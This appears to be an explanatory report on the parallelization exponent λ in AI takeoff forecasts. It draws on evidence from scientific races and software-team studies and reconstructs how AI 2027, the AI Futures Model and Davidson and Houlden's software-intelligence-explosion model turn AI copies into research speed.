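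*Scooped!*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examines modern races in structural biology to work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and its records show when two teams were working on the same structure without having seen each other's results. Hill and Stein found that the losing teams were only about 2.5% less likely to publish, but their papers were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations.

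So most of the losing teams finished work that another team had already done. The study does not show how common such races are across all research, and it misses teams that gave up before depositing a structure. Citations measure credit, and a second paper can earn credit without adding much knowledge.

Some duplicated work is useful, however. In 1995, a team using rubidium produced the first dilute-gas Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. Lin and colleagues recount that another team soon made one from sodium that was more than 100 times larger. The second experiment made the phenomenon much easier to study, but a count of distinct discoveries would give it no value.

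Racing can also lower the quality of the winning result. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that teams competed most over the most promising protein structures, and finished them faster and less accurately. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first.

### Software teams

The best-known argument against large teams comes from software engineering. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. If everyone on a team of n people must talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 communication links, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100.

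Under this argument, the exponent changes with team size. Suppose each link takes up 1% of both people's time. A team of ten then gets as much done as 9.1 people working without interruption, a team of 50 as much as 25.5, and a team of 100 only as much as one person. Output peaks at around 50 people and then falls. Managers avoid this decline by limiting who has to talk to whom. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 links instead of 4,950. This works only if the project can be divided that way.

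Studies of open-source projects disagree on whether λ is above or below 1. Didier Sornette and colleagues studied 164 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and concluded that output rises more than proportionally with team size, which would put λ above 1. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects and found λ below 1 in all of them. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports that the fall in productivity in the second study was related to how much denser the network of developers editing each other's code became as teams grew, which fits Brooks's argument.

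Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects, since Scholtes and colleagues had selected only those with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each team's method to the other team's projects, and found that the result depended more on the method than on the projects. The exponent was below 1 for 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample when they used Scholtes's method, and above 1 for 55 of 58 projects from Scholtes's sample when they used Sornette's.

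Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's method appears to have discarded periods in which the relation between team size and output was statistically weak, which removed many of the low exponents. Scholtes's method included the first days of each project, when a few developers often upload code they had written earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. Correcting both biases only partly resolved the disagreement.

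The studies also counted team members over different periods, which may matter as much. Sornette and colleagues counted only people who contributed in a given five-day window, so a busy week automatically has both a larger team and more output, even if nobody joined the project. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed over 295 days, including people who had since stopped. Gut and Goldman did not test how much the length of these windows affected the results.

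Later work suggests that λ may be slightly above 1 for small teams and below 1 for large ones. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote 2022) found slight increasing returns for teams of fewer than 20 contributors and diminishing returns for larger ones. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues 2019) found increasing returns in open-source groups with fewer than 20 members, though the returns weakened above ten members. These groups were more productive when a few people did most of the work.

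All of these studies measure output by how much code people change, which is a poor measure of progress. A developer who replaces 1,000 lines with 50 better ones may have contributed more than one who adds 1,000. Volunteers also tend to join projects already doing well, so success may lead to larger teams. Companies assign their developers, but a study of industrial projects that Gut and Goldman summarize could not establish increasing or diminishing returns in most cases.

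### From one team to a whole field

Takeoff models apply λ to a workforce at least as large as a whole research field. Returns to adding people can be higher for a field than for one team. With an exponent of 0.57, a biology group with ten times as many people publishes only 3.7 times as many papers. But ten separate groups of the original size could publish ten times as many papers as one, if each had a good leader and they didn't duplicate each other's work. A company with 100,000 copies would presumably divide them into many teams.

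Returns to a whole field can also be lower than returns to a single team, because one team's gain may be another's loss. Suppose two equal firms compete to patent the same 100 inventions, and each gets 50. If one firm doubles its research and now gets two thirds of the patents, or 67, its own exponent is log 1.33 / log 2, or about 0.4. But the two firms together still patent 100 inventions, so the exponent for the field is zero. Spillovers have the opposite effect, because other firms can learn from an invention that appears only in its owner's patent count. A firm-level estimate could therefore be too high or too low for the field, and the studies of individual firms can't show which.

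Almost all of this evidence also comes from changes in workforce far smaller than those in takeoff models. The largest group in the British study had 31 people, about four times the average. If an average group grew a hundredfold, to 730 people, the 0.57 exponent would imply 14 times as many papers. The straight line that Cook and colleagues fitted to the same groups would imply 63 times as many, which corresponds to an average exponent of 0.9.

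## How did AI 2027 and its successor turn copies into research speed?

AI 2027 directly estimates how much faster research would go with 30 times as many researchers. That estimate implies an exponent, which was not taken from studies of human teams. The later AI Futures Model has an explicit exponent of 0.5, but applies it only to coding. In both forecasts, a shortage of experiment compute matters at least as much as λ.

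### From 30 times the speed to 25 times the progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a progress multiplier of 25 for a milestone they call the superhuman AI researcher. This is an AI system that is as skilled as the best human AI researcher, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for a company to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. The multiplier is much smaller than the increase in labor, which is 900-fold (30 × 30).

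They started from an imaginary company that replaces each researcher with a digital copy, and then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on research speed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | none given | Informal polls about compute |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 times | 1.5–6 | The forecasters' judgment |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | 1.25–5 | Survey of eight lab staff |
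| Less diversity | about 0.5 times | 0.25–0.95 | Guess |
| All four together | 26 times | 8–139 | |

The first factor is far below 30 because the company has no more chips than before. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of work. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at leading AI companies probably depend more on compute. They extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which gives a factor of roughly 7 (22% of 30). The formula in their footnote gives 26%, however, which would make the factor nearly 8. Lifland would have raised the factor to about 10 because AIs don't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred 7.

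Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a 30-fold increase in researchers would make research 3 times as fast. They had no survey for this increase, so they based the estimate on what the extra researchers could do while experiment compute was scarce. For example, the researchers could watch each experiment as it ran and stop it as soon as another looked more useful. They could also put more thought into designing each experiment, or work on theory, which needs few expensive experiments.

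The quality factor of 2.5 is the square root of the 6.25-fold gain from the modelers' survey of OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. They took the square root because a real company already employs some of its best people. The last factor accounts for copies of one model having the same blind spots.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried two other methods. In the first, they multiplied separate estimates for each way AI researchers could help and got 417, which they thought was too high. The second used interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast, and on average expected AI progress to be about 5 times faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a report on interviews with AI researchers, gives a range of 2 to 20 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5 to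 get the effect on software alone, since about half of current progress comes from more training compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gives about 25 again.

The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because only the step-by-step estimate includes a factor of about 0.5 for lost diversity. With the same factor, the interview-based multiplier would be about 12.

### The exponent behind the factor of 3

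If 30 times as many researchers make research 3 times as fast, the exponent is log 3 / log 30, or 0.32. The 90% interval for the speedup, 1.5 to 6, corresponds to exponents from 0.12 to 0.53. At 0.32, a company with 100 times as many researchers would progress 4.4 times as fast.

But the exponent of 0.32 reflects more than losses from parallel work, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that experiment compute was already the bottleneck. They estimated that even a 30-fold increase in serial speed, which involves no such losses, would speed up research only 7-fold. That implies an exponent of log 7 / log 30, or 0.57, which is close to the 0.55 on labor in Greenblatt's rule of thumb.

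Dividing one exponent by the other roughly corrects for compute. Suppose research speed is proportional to labor raised to the power 0.57 when compute is fixed, and labor is serial speed times N^λ. The exponent on the number of copies is then 0.57 × λ. Setting this equal to 0.32 gives a λ of about 0.56, with a range from 0.21 to 0.92. Their judgment may imply a higher λ, because they considered the extra researchers after the 30-fold increase in speed, when compute was scarcer and additional labor would have helped less.

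Other parts of the forecast imply different values:

| Estimate | Gain from 30 times as many copies | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step estimate | 3 times | 0.32 |
| Better choice of experiments through numbers alone | 2–8 times | 0.20–0.61 |
| Interviews, after removing the factor of 7 for speed | 1.4 times | 0.10 |
| Coding by superhuman coders | at most 3.3 times | at most 0.35 |

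The second row is one of the factors behind the total of 417. The last row comes from an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, which matches the best human coders but not the best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that 30 times the speed, 30 times as many copies and higher quality would together make coding about 100 times as fast. Speed alone accounts for a factor of 30, which leaves 3.3 for the extra copies and higher quality combined. A shortage of experiment compute should matter much less for coding, so even the λ of 0.56 may be higher than they had in mind.

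*Takeoff Forecast* has no explicit exponent for the number of researchers in its text, footnotes or appendix. The only power law in its step-by-step estimate is for compute. Its parameter r describes the returns to research effort accumulated over years, so λ can't be derived from it. As Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the simulation, it doesn't need an exponent either, because they give it a progress multiplier for each milestone and it fills in the values between them.

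The factor of 3 still affects the speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates are that humans alone would need 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to reach a superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. Their multipliers at the four milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. If the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones, these medians imply a takeoff of about 10 months. Replacing the factor of 3 with 1.5 halves the last three multipliers and stretches takeoff to about 17 months, while replacing it with 6 shortens takeoff to between 6 and 7 months. The length of takeoff therefore varies by a factor of about 2.7 across the 90% interval for parallel labor.

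The effect is this small partly because the number of copies enters the calculation only once. The increases from 25 to 250 and then to 2,000 come from better research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI 2027's forecast of a year of explosive progress depends mostly on how much better AI researchers become, and less on how many there are.

The forecast also had less influence on the scenario than its place in the appendices suggests. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that it affected the spacing of the milestones but mainly set out the team's reasoning. Changing the speed of takeoff would have meant rewriting much of the story. By contrast, the team finished most of the compute forecast earlier and used its numbers more or less directly in the scenario.

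### How 200,000 copies became 50,000 coders

AI 2027 describes 200,000 copies of an AI model as a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast. The reduction from 200,000 to 50,000 is not a parallelization penalty, though it is easy to mistake for one.

The speed comes from how quickly each copy generates text. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 400 tokens a second, or roughly 300 words. *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, so 300 would be about 30 times. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the milestone by how quickly an agent finishes tasks, and an agent that thinks 30 times as fast but makes more mistakes would not finish them 30 times as fast.

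Kokotajlo and Lifland don't derive the ratio of four copies to one coder, but they explain in a footnote that one agent may use several copies at once, for instance by making many attempts at a task and keeping the best. This probably accounts for the other three copies per coder. On this reading, the ratio is the same for a workforce of any size, so doubling the copies to 400,000 would double the coders to 100,000, with no loss from parallel work.

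The 50,000 coders are about 30 times the company's projected human research staff, which must therefore be around 1,700. Multiplying the 50,000 by their speed, 30 times a human's, suggests a workforce of 1.5 million people. In the next step, though, Kokotajlo and Lifland credited that workforce with only 21 times the progress of the human staff, before any allowance for quality or diversity. They got 21 by multiplying a factor of 7 for speed by a factor of 3 for numbers.

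### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The company could also have used the same chips to run far more copies, or far fewer at a much higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out two extremes for 1,000 specialized chips, which together have the computing power of 100,000 H100s:

- 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each
- 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each

The difference comes from how chips read memory. To generate one more token for each copy, a chip has to read the whole model, which is 5 terabytes in this example, plus about 25 gigabytes of stored context per copy. If 440 copies share a chip, the chip reads the model once for all of them, but their stored contexts add 11 terabytes. The chip can read 720 terabytes a second, so it can read those 16 terabytes 45 times a second.

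At the fast extreme, the forecast spreads the model over ten chips and serves only ten copies at a time. Together the chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, almost all of it the model itself, so each copy gets 1,350 tokens a second. But each reading of the model now serves only ten copies, so the 440,000 slow copies generate almost 15 times as many tokens in total.

*Compute Forecast* does not work out which extreme produces more research, but we can calculate it if output is serial speed times N^λ, as in the earlier formula. The fast copies' speed then multiplies their relative output by 30, and the slow copies' numbers multiply theirs by 440^λ. These factors are equal when λ is log 30 / log 440, or about 0.56, so the many slow copies produce more research than the few fast ones only if λ is higher than that.

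A company would rarely want either extreme. For early 2027, the forecast has 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, or 75,000 copies per 1,000 chips. The next table compares that mix with both extremes, again using the formula:

| λ | 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens/s | 75,000 copies at 230 tokens/s | 440,000 copies at 45 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
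| 0.7 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

The middle option is best for any λ between about 0.41 and 0.92. It generates nearly as many total tokens as the slow extreme, and each copy is five times as fast. *Compute Forecast* reaches a similar mix without an exponent by assuming a "roughly even preference" for copies and speed through 2027. It projects a slight shift toward speed in 2028, as the returns to more copies diminish.

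This comparison should use the λ corrected for compute, because a shortage of experiment compute reduces the benefit of both fast copies and numerous ones, and so largely cancels out. The uncorrected value, 0.32, would count the shortage against the number of copies but not their speed, wrongly favoring the fast extreme. The corrected value, 0.56, is almost exactly the value that produces a tie. The calculation also assumes that ten chips can share a model without delays in passing data between them, which overstates the advantage of fast copies.

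A company also has to decide how many chips to use for running copies. In the forecast, by late 2027 the company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Running more copies, according to the forecast, would create an "abundance of research labour" and a shortage of experiment compute.

The numbers in *Takeoff Forecast* imply a different split. If both exponents are constant, a company does best by dividing its chips in proportion to them. The exponent is 0.32 for copies and about 0.40 for experiment compute, where the second figure comes from the assumption that a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the speed. The company would then use about 18% of its compute for copies and 23% for experiments. A 6% share for copies makes sense only if the exponent for further copies has fallen to about 0.07 by then. The forecasters may well have expected this, but it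 means that their two forecasts do not share one fixed exponent.

*Compute Forecast* also confirms that little of the scenario's acceleration comes from the number of copies. During 2027, the company's copies double from 300,000 to 600,000, and their speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens a second. With λ at 0.5, these two changes together would raise research output by a factor of 2.6, while the progress multiplier in the same table rises by a factor of 500, from 4 to 2,000.

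### The square-root rule in the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace AI 2027's forecasts of timelines and takeoff. It calculates research speed from its inputs instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone:

1. The model adds up the coding labor of humans and AIs across many kinds of tasks.
2. It raises the total to the power λ, with a default of 0.5, to get serial coding labor.
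3. It combines serial coding labor with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets through experiments.
4. It multiplies throughput by research taste to get research effort.
5. Research effort improves AI software according to Jones's equation, with β setting how quickly improvements get harder to find.

λ appears only in the second step, where an exponent of 0.5 amounts to taking a square root. The developers distinguish between parallel uplift, which is how many times as many engineers the AI's help is worth, and serial uplift, which is how many times as fast those engineers would have to work to get the same result. At the end of 2025, they estimated that AI gave the leading companies a parallel coding uplift of 1.8. The serial uplift was therefore √1.8, or about 1.3.

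The factor of 2.8 from Kwa's figures for Anthropic is also a square root, √8, but it comes from the share of time researchers spend coding, not from parallel work. Both could apply at once. If eight times as much code is worth only as much as the output of eight times as many engineers, coding is effectively 2.8 times as fast, and a researcher who codes half the time is only about 1.7 times as productive.

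The model applies a separate penalty to experiment compute, an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as many chips for experiments count as only about 4.5 times as much.

Research taste has no such exponent, because the newer model uses the average taste of the company's researchers. Once AIs have replaced all the humans, a million copies with a given level of taste choose experiments no better than one copy. Extra copies help only by getting more coding done. *Takeoff Forecast* had allowed for a gain of 2 to 8 times in research taste from the number of copies alone, in the method that gave 417.

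The evidence for 0.5 is thin. When they released the model, the developers said that only some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The value is at least close to other people's guesses. In an informal online discussion, for example, one forecaster gave a median of about 0.55 for adding researchers to an existing large team and thought 0.4 was also plausible.

### How much the exponent moves the results

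The choice of λ matters much less in the AI Futures Model than in the simple formula N^λ, because experiment compute limits what extra coding can achieve. Even with unlimited coding labor, the developers expected research to go 2 to 201 times faster (a 90% interval).

Their published equations show how this limit weakens the exponent. The next table holds experiment compute and research taste fixed and sets the limit for unlimited coding at 20, the midpoint of the developers' interval on a log scale. The table is a reconstruction, not output from the model, but at a coding uplift of 1.8 it gives an overall research speedup of 1.1, the same as the model gave for the end of 2025 with Lifland's parameters.

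| Coding labor compared with humans alone | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 times | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With 10,000 times the coding labor, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 makes research 2.3 times as fast, compared with 40 times as fast in the simple formula. With λ at 0.5, the exponent on research as a whole starts at about 0.19 and falls to about 0.11 by the time coding labor has grown 10,000-fold.

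The exponent matters even less for whether progress accelerates after AIs have taken over all the research. In the simplest model, that depends on whether λ is larger than β, but the AI Futures Model focuses on whether research taste alone can drive acceleration. It can, regardless of λ, if each gain in AI capability improves taste more than it makes further gains harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better software) raises taste by 0.248 doublings, but raises the research effort needed for the same rate of progress by 0.315 doublings. Taste alone is therefore not enough in the median case, though it is in 38% of the simulations.

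A reader's summary of the developers' sensitivity analysis supports this picture. It lists the parameters that most affect the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence, including how fast AI research taste improves, how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast research could go with unlimited coding labor. The parallelization exponent is not on the list.

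In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which made both forecasts, began simulating the training runs needed to turn better software into better models. This slowed the simulated takeoff somewhat. The project also raised some estimates of research taste but mentioned no change to λ. One of the three forecasters worried about unknown serial bottlenecks and gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months. A λ below 1 cannot represent such a minimum, because in the formula, adding copies always shortens the wait.

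The distinction between parallel and serial uplift matters for a new reason in the update, which uses coding uplift to predict when AI will fully automate coding. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2 and that full automation requires 20. He assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so full automation would be about 21 months away.

The model calculates uplift from total coding labor, which suggests that the 20 refers to the equivalent number of engineers. But the update also describes uplift as a speedup, and an engineer who reports working twice as fast may mean that projects take half as long. Under the square-root rule, AI would then already be equivalent to having four times as many engineers. With the same doubling time, full automation would be 13 months away instead of 21.

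### Objections to the exponent

One reader of the AI Futures Model questioned whether AIs should have the same exponent as people. A company of AI researchers might coordinate better than a human one and lose less to parallel work, or learn to run experiments with less compute. One of the developers agreed that the model should ideally have separate penalties for AIs and humans. The same reader doubted that the formula for combining labor with compute holds at extreme values, since its parameters come from asking people about human researchers. If it doesn't, the model may be more sensitive to λ than the table above shows.

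The AI Futures Model has no separate term for serial speed. It measures AI coding labor as compute times efficiency, so a copy that works twice as fast counts the same as two copies, and the square root shrinks both gains. Suppose AI coders are 30 times as numerous as the humans they replace and 30 times as fast. The model would treat this as 900 times the labor, for a serial uplift of √900, or 30. If the square root applied only to the number of copies, the uplift would be 30 × √30, or about 164. The model therefore probably understates the value of speed. Kokotajlo has raised a concern in the other direction. He wants to look further into serial speed as a bottleneck, because the model assumes that experiment compute will be the limit.

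The formula for serial coding labor also has no upper limit, a feature that Trammell criticizes in AI forecasting models generally. In the AI Futures Model, only experiment compute prevents research speed from growing indefinitely as coders are added.

A different objection is that 0.5 is too high. Another forecaster compared notes with the developers and put the exponent in their own model between 0.1 and 0.3. With an exponent of 0.2, a parallel uplift of 100 would be equivalent to a serial uplift of 2.5 instead of 10.

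The gap may be smaller than it looks, because models separate the effects of labor and compute differently. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies one exponent, α, directly to the effect of labor on research output and another to the effect of compute. In that model, humans concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do. If AI automates 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labor, and research speeds up by a factor of 10^α. The number of AI copies makes no difference while humans are still the bottleneck.

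An exponent like α already accounts for labor's limited role in research, so the right comparison is with the AI Futures Model's exponent for research as a whole. With λ at 0.5, that exponent is also between 0.1 and 0.3, starting at about 0.19. If the other forecaster's 0.1 to 0.3 works like α, the two models differ little in how much extra labor adds to research.

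## What values do Davidson's and Forethought's models use, and what do they change?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, set the parallelization exponent, λ, at 0.7 in a 2023 model of AI takeoff and at 0.6 in a 2025 one. In models like these, λ can affect how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, and whether progress then accelerates or slows down. Whether it accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, which forecasters can estimate without knowing λ. So forecasts of acceleration depend less on the choice of λ than one might expect.

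### The 2023 penalty

Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, covers the whole transition to advanced AI, including spending on chips, hardware research and the period when AI can do only part of the work. It predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The model applies an "R&D parallelization penalty" of 0.7 to hardware and software research, so ten times the research effort gives five times the progress.

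A critic argued for an exponent of 0.1. Davidson accepted that his penalty might be too mild, but thought some of the evidence for a harsher penalty was misleading. When spending on a field rises quickly, part of the money goes to higher salaries, which makes extra spending look less productive than extra people. Davidson had based his growth rates on how fast the number of people could rise, so he didn't want the exponent to include rising pay. He also expected a milder penalty for AI, since adding copies doesn't lower their average skill.

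The critic's five-year delay, from 2040 to 2045, applies to the model's best-guess settings. Under its aggressive settings, which put full automation in 2027, the delay is about two years. Both delays are modest for such a large change in the exponent, partly because the model assumes that 2020 algorithms would be good enough for full automation, given enough compute.

As one reader pointed out, the penalty applies to more than people working side by side, despite its name. The formula calculates total research output from all inputs, raises that total to the power 0.7, and adds the result to accumulated progress. If AI tools made every researcher twice as fast, without adding any researchers, the model would add only 1.6 times as much progress.

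Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, also applies Jones-style growth equations to hardware and software research. Its research input is money, and users can change the returns to that spending. An exponent on spending should be lower than λ if rapid hiring pushes up pay. *GATE* also has a single planner who chooses spending for the whole economy and would take duplicated work into account, unlike the competing firms in Jones and Williams's model.

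### Deriving the threshold

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software alone, with no new chips, could plausibly make AI progress faster and faster. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger.

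The simplest version of this argument uses Jones's equation, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × S^λ, where A is the level of AI software and S is the number of copies doing research.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's compute is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies on the same chips, so S is proportional to A. Replacing S with A gives the growth rate of software:

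**(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)**

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves only if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1.

The next table shows what happens when a company replaces its researchers with 100 times as many copies of equal skill and speed. It leaves out experiment compute and assumes software had been doubling every three months.

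| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Speedup when the copies take over | 16 times | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of software | +7% | −7% | +5% |
| Speedup after ten doublings | 32 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Time taken by those ten doublings | 1.4 months | 6.6 months | 3.9 months |

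Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 while β stays at 0.5 makes progress slow down instead of accelerate. Lowering both in proportion leaves r at 1.2, so progress still accelerates but starts 2.5 times slower. Steady historical growth fits the first and last columns equally well.

Even with r below 1, as in the middle column, software improves about a thousandfold in under seven months. The speedup comes only from having more copies at the start, and it gradually wears off.

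### Estimating r without λ

Eth and Davidson tested the threshold by comparing the rate of software improvement to the growth rate of the research workforce. The steady-state formula gives r = 2 if software efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve months.

The hard part is measuring software progress. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. The cost of running a model at a given level has halved about every 3.6 months, though some of that comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a halving time of six months for both. Training efficiency in image recognition doubled more slowly, every 16 months. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range for r as 1 to 4.

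Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrived at a median of 1.2 by starting from the best-measured field and adjusting:

| Starting point or adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
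| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods improve models after training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy improvements from working at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030, as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are rough guesses, and Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two estimates for image recognition. A method that holds performance fixed found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch's method found that it doubled every nine.

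No step uses a value for λ, but the second depends on it indirectly. Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent copies, so a more capable model counts as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. If λ is low, extra copies add little, so a given gain in capability equals more copies. For example, a gain that makes research 1.5 times as fast has the same effect as about twice as many copies if λ is 0.6, but nearly four times as many if λ is 0.3. The second step should therefore raise r by more if λ is lower. Davidson and Houlden simply double r, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

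### The 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden chose a λ of 0.6 and said they knew of no good evidence about its value. They referred readers to the explanation of the parallelization penalty in the 2023 model.

They then multiplied it by 0.5, because they assumed that labor and experiment compute each account for half of software progress. The result, which they call p, is the exponent on the number of copies when experiment compute is fixed. Its median is 0.3, so 100 times as many copies make research four times as fast. AI 2027's forecast implies almost the same exponent, 0.32.

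The simulations sample p between 0.15 and 0.6. If labor's share stays at 0.5, this range corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2. The top of the range therefore requires either more than proportional returns to parallel work or a labor share above the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden assumed.

λ first matters when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. One of their ways of estimating the effect treats speed and numbers separately:

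- Thinking 30 times as fast makes research 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, as fast.
- Having 30 times as many researchers makes it 30^0.3, or 2.8 times, as fast.

Together, these make software progress about 15 times as fast. It would be about 9 times as fast with a λ of 0.3, and 30 times as fast with a λ of 1.

The reader's complaint about the 2023 formula also applies to this estimate. Here λ reduces only the gain from the number of copies, but in the model's main equation it applies to labor and experiment compute together, including the speed of each copy. For the same 900-fold increase in labor, the main equation gives a speedup of 900^0.3, or 7.7. The choice of what the exponent covers therefore halves or doubles the estimate, even though λ is 0.6 in both cases.

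Davidson and Houlden's simulations sample the initial speedup between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, instead of using either figure directly. Most of their other methods gave higher numbers, including 10 and 28 from surveys of researchers and 21 from AI 2027's estimates. They chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

### How λ changes the pace afterwards

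After the initial speedup, Davidson and Houlden calculate how long each doubling of software takes from the one before:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. The next table gives the change in doubling time for the lowest, median and highest values of p and r:

| | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
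|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.15 | 17% longer | 2% shorter | 7% shorter |
| p = 0.3 | 37% longer | 3% shorter | 14% shorter |
| p = 0.6 | 87% longer | 7% shorter | 26% shorter |

A lower p weakens any acceleration and makes any slowdown more gradual. It can't change whether progress accelerates or slows, because the simulations draw p and r independently. With r fixed, a lower p implies a proportionally lower β, as in the last column of the earlier table.

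Davidson and Houlden considered the objection that they should have sampled λ and β instead of r, because those are more basic. They kept r because that is what historical data measure. If the data show an r of 2, someone who believes in a high λ should also believe in a high β. If they had fixed β at 0.25, the value their medians imply, the range for p alone would have moved r from 0.6 to 2.4, from well below the threshold to well above it.

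The equation by itself would make software infinitely good within a finite time if r stayed above 1. To prevent this, the model lowers r by a constant amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limits of what software can do. Davidson and Houlden put those limits 6 to 16 years away at recent rates of progress. In the median case, r starts at 1.2, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, and progress begins to slow.

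Acceleration therefore adds little to the initial jump in the median case. Applying the formula step by step gives software progress that starts at 8 times its recent pace and peaks at about 9.3 times. The peak is 8.6 times with p at 0.15 and 10.9 times with p at 0.6.

The independent draw for the initial speedup therefore matters. If the real λ is low, AI researchers should give a smaller boost at the start, but the simulations can combine a low p with a 32-fold speedup. In the model, halving the initial speedup doubles the time everything takes. Based on Davidson and Houlden's own estimate, a λ of 0.3 instead of 0.6 would reduce the speedup from 15 to 9 and make the whole process take two thirds longer, an effect that changing p alone misses.

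The simulations give about a 60% chance that better software compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of overall AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Adding the time needed to retrain models barely changes the results. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

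### An r of 4 or 1.2

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4, more than three times Davidson's 1.2. Very little of this gap can come from λ, because the two exponents on the number of copies, 0.32 and 0.3, would make r differ by only 7%.

Any disagreement about λ would also have to be implausibly large. With β at 0.25, an r of 4 requires p to be 1. If labor accounts for half of progress, λ would then have to be 2, meaning that doubling both the researchers and their experiment compute would make research four times as fast.

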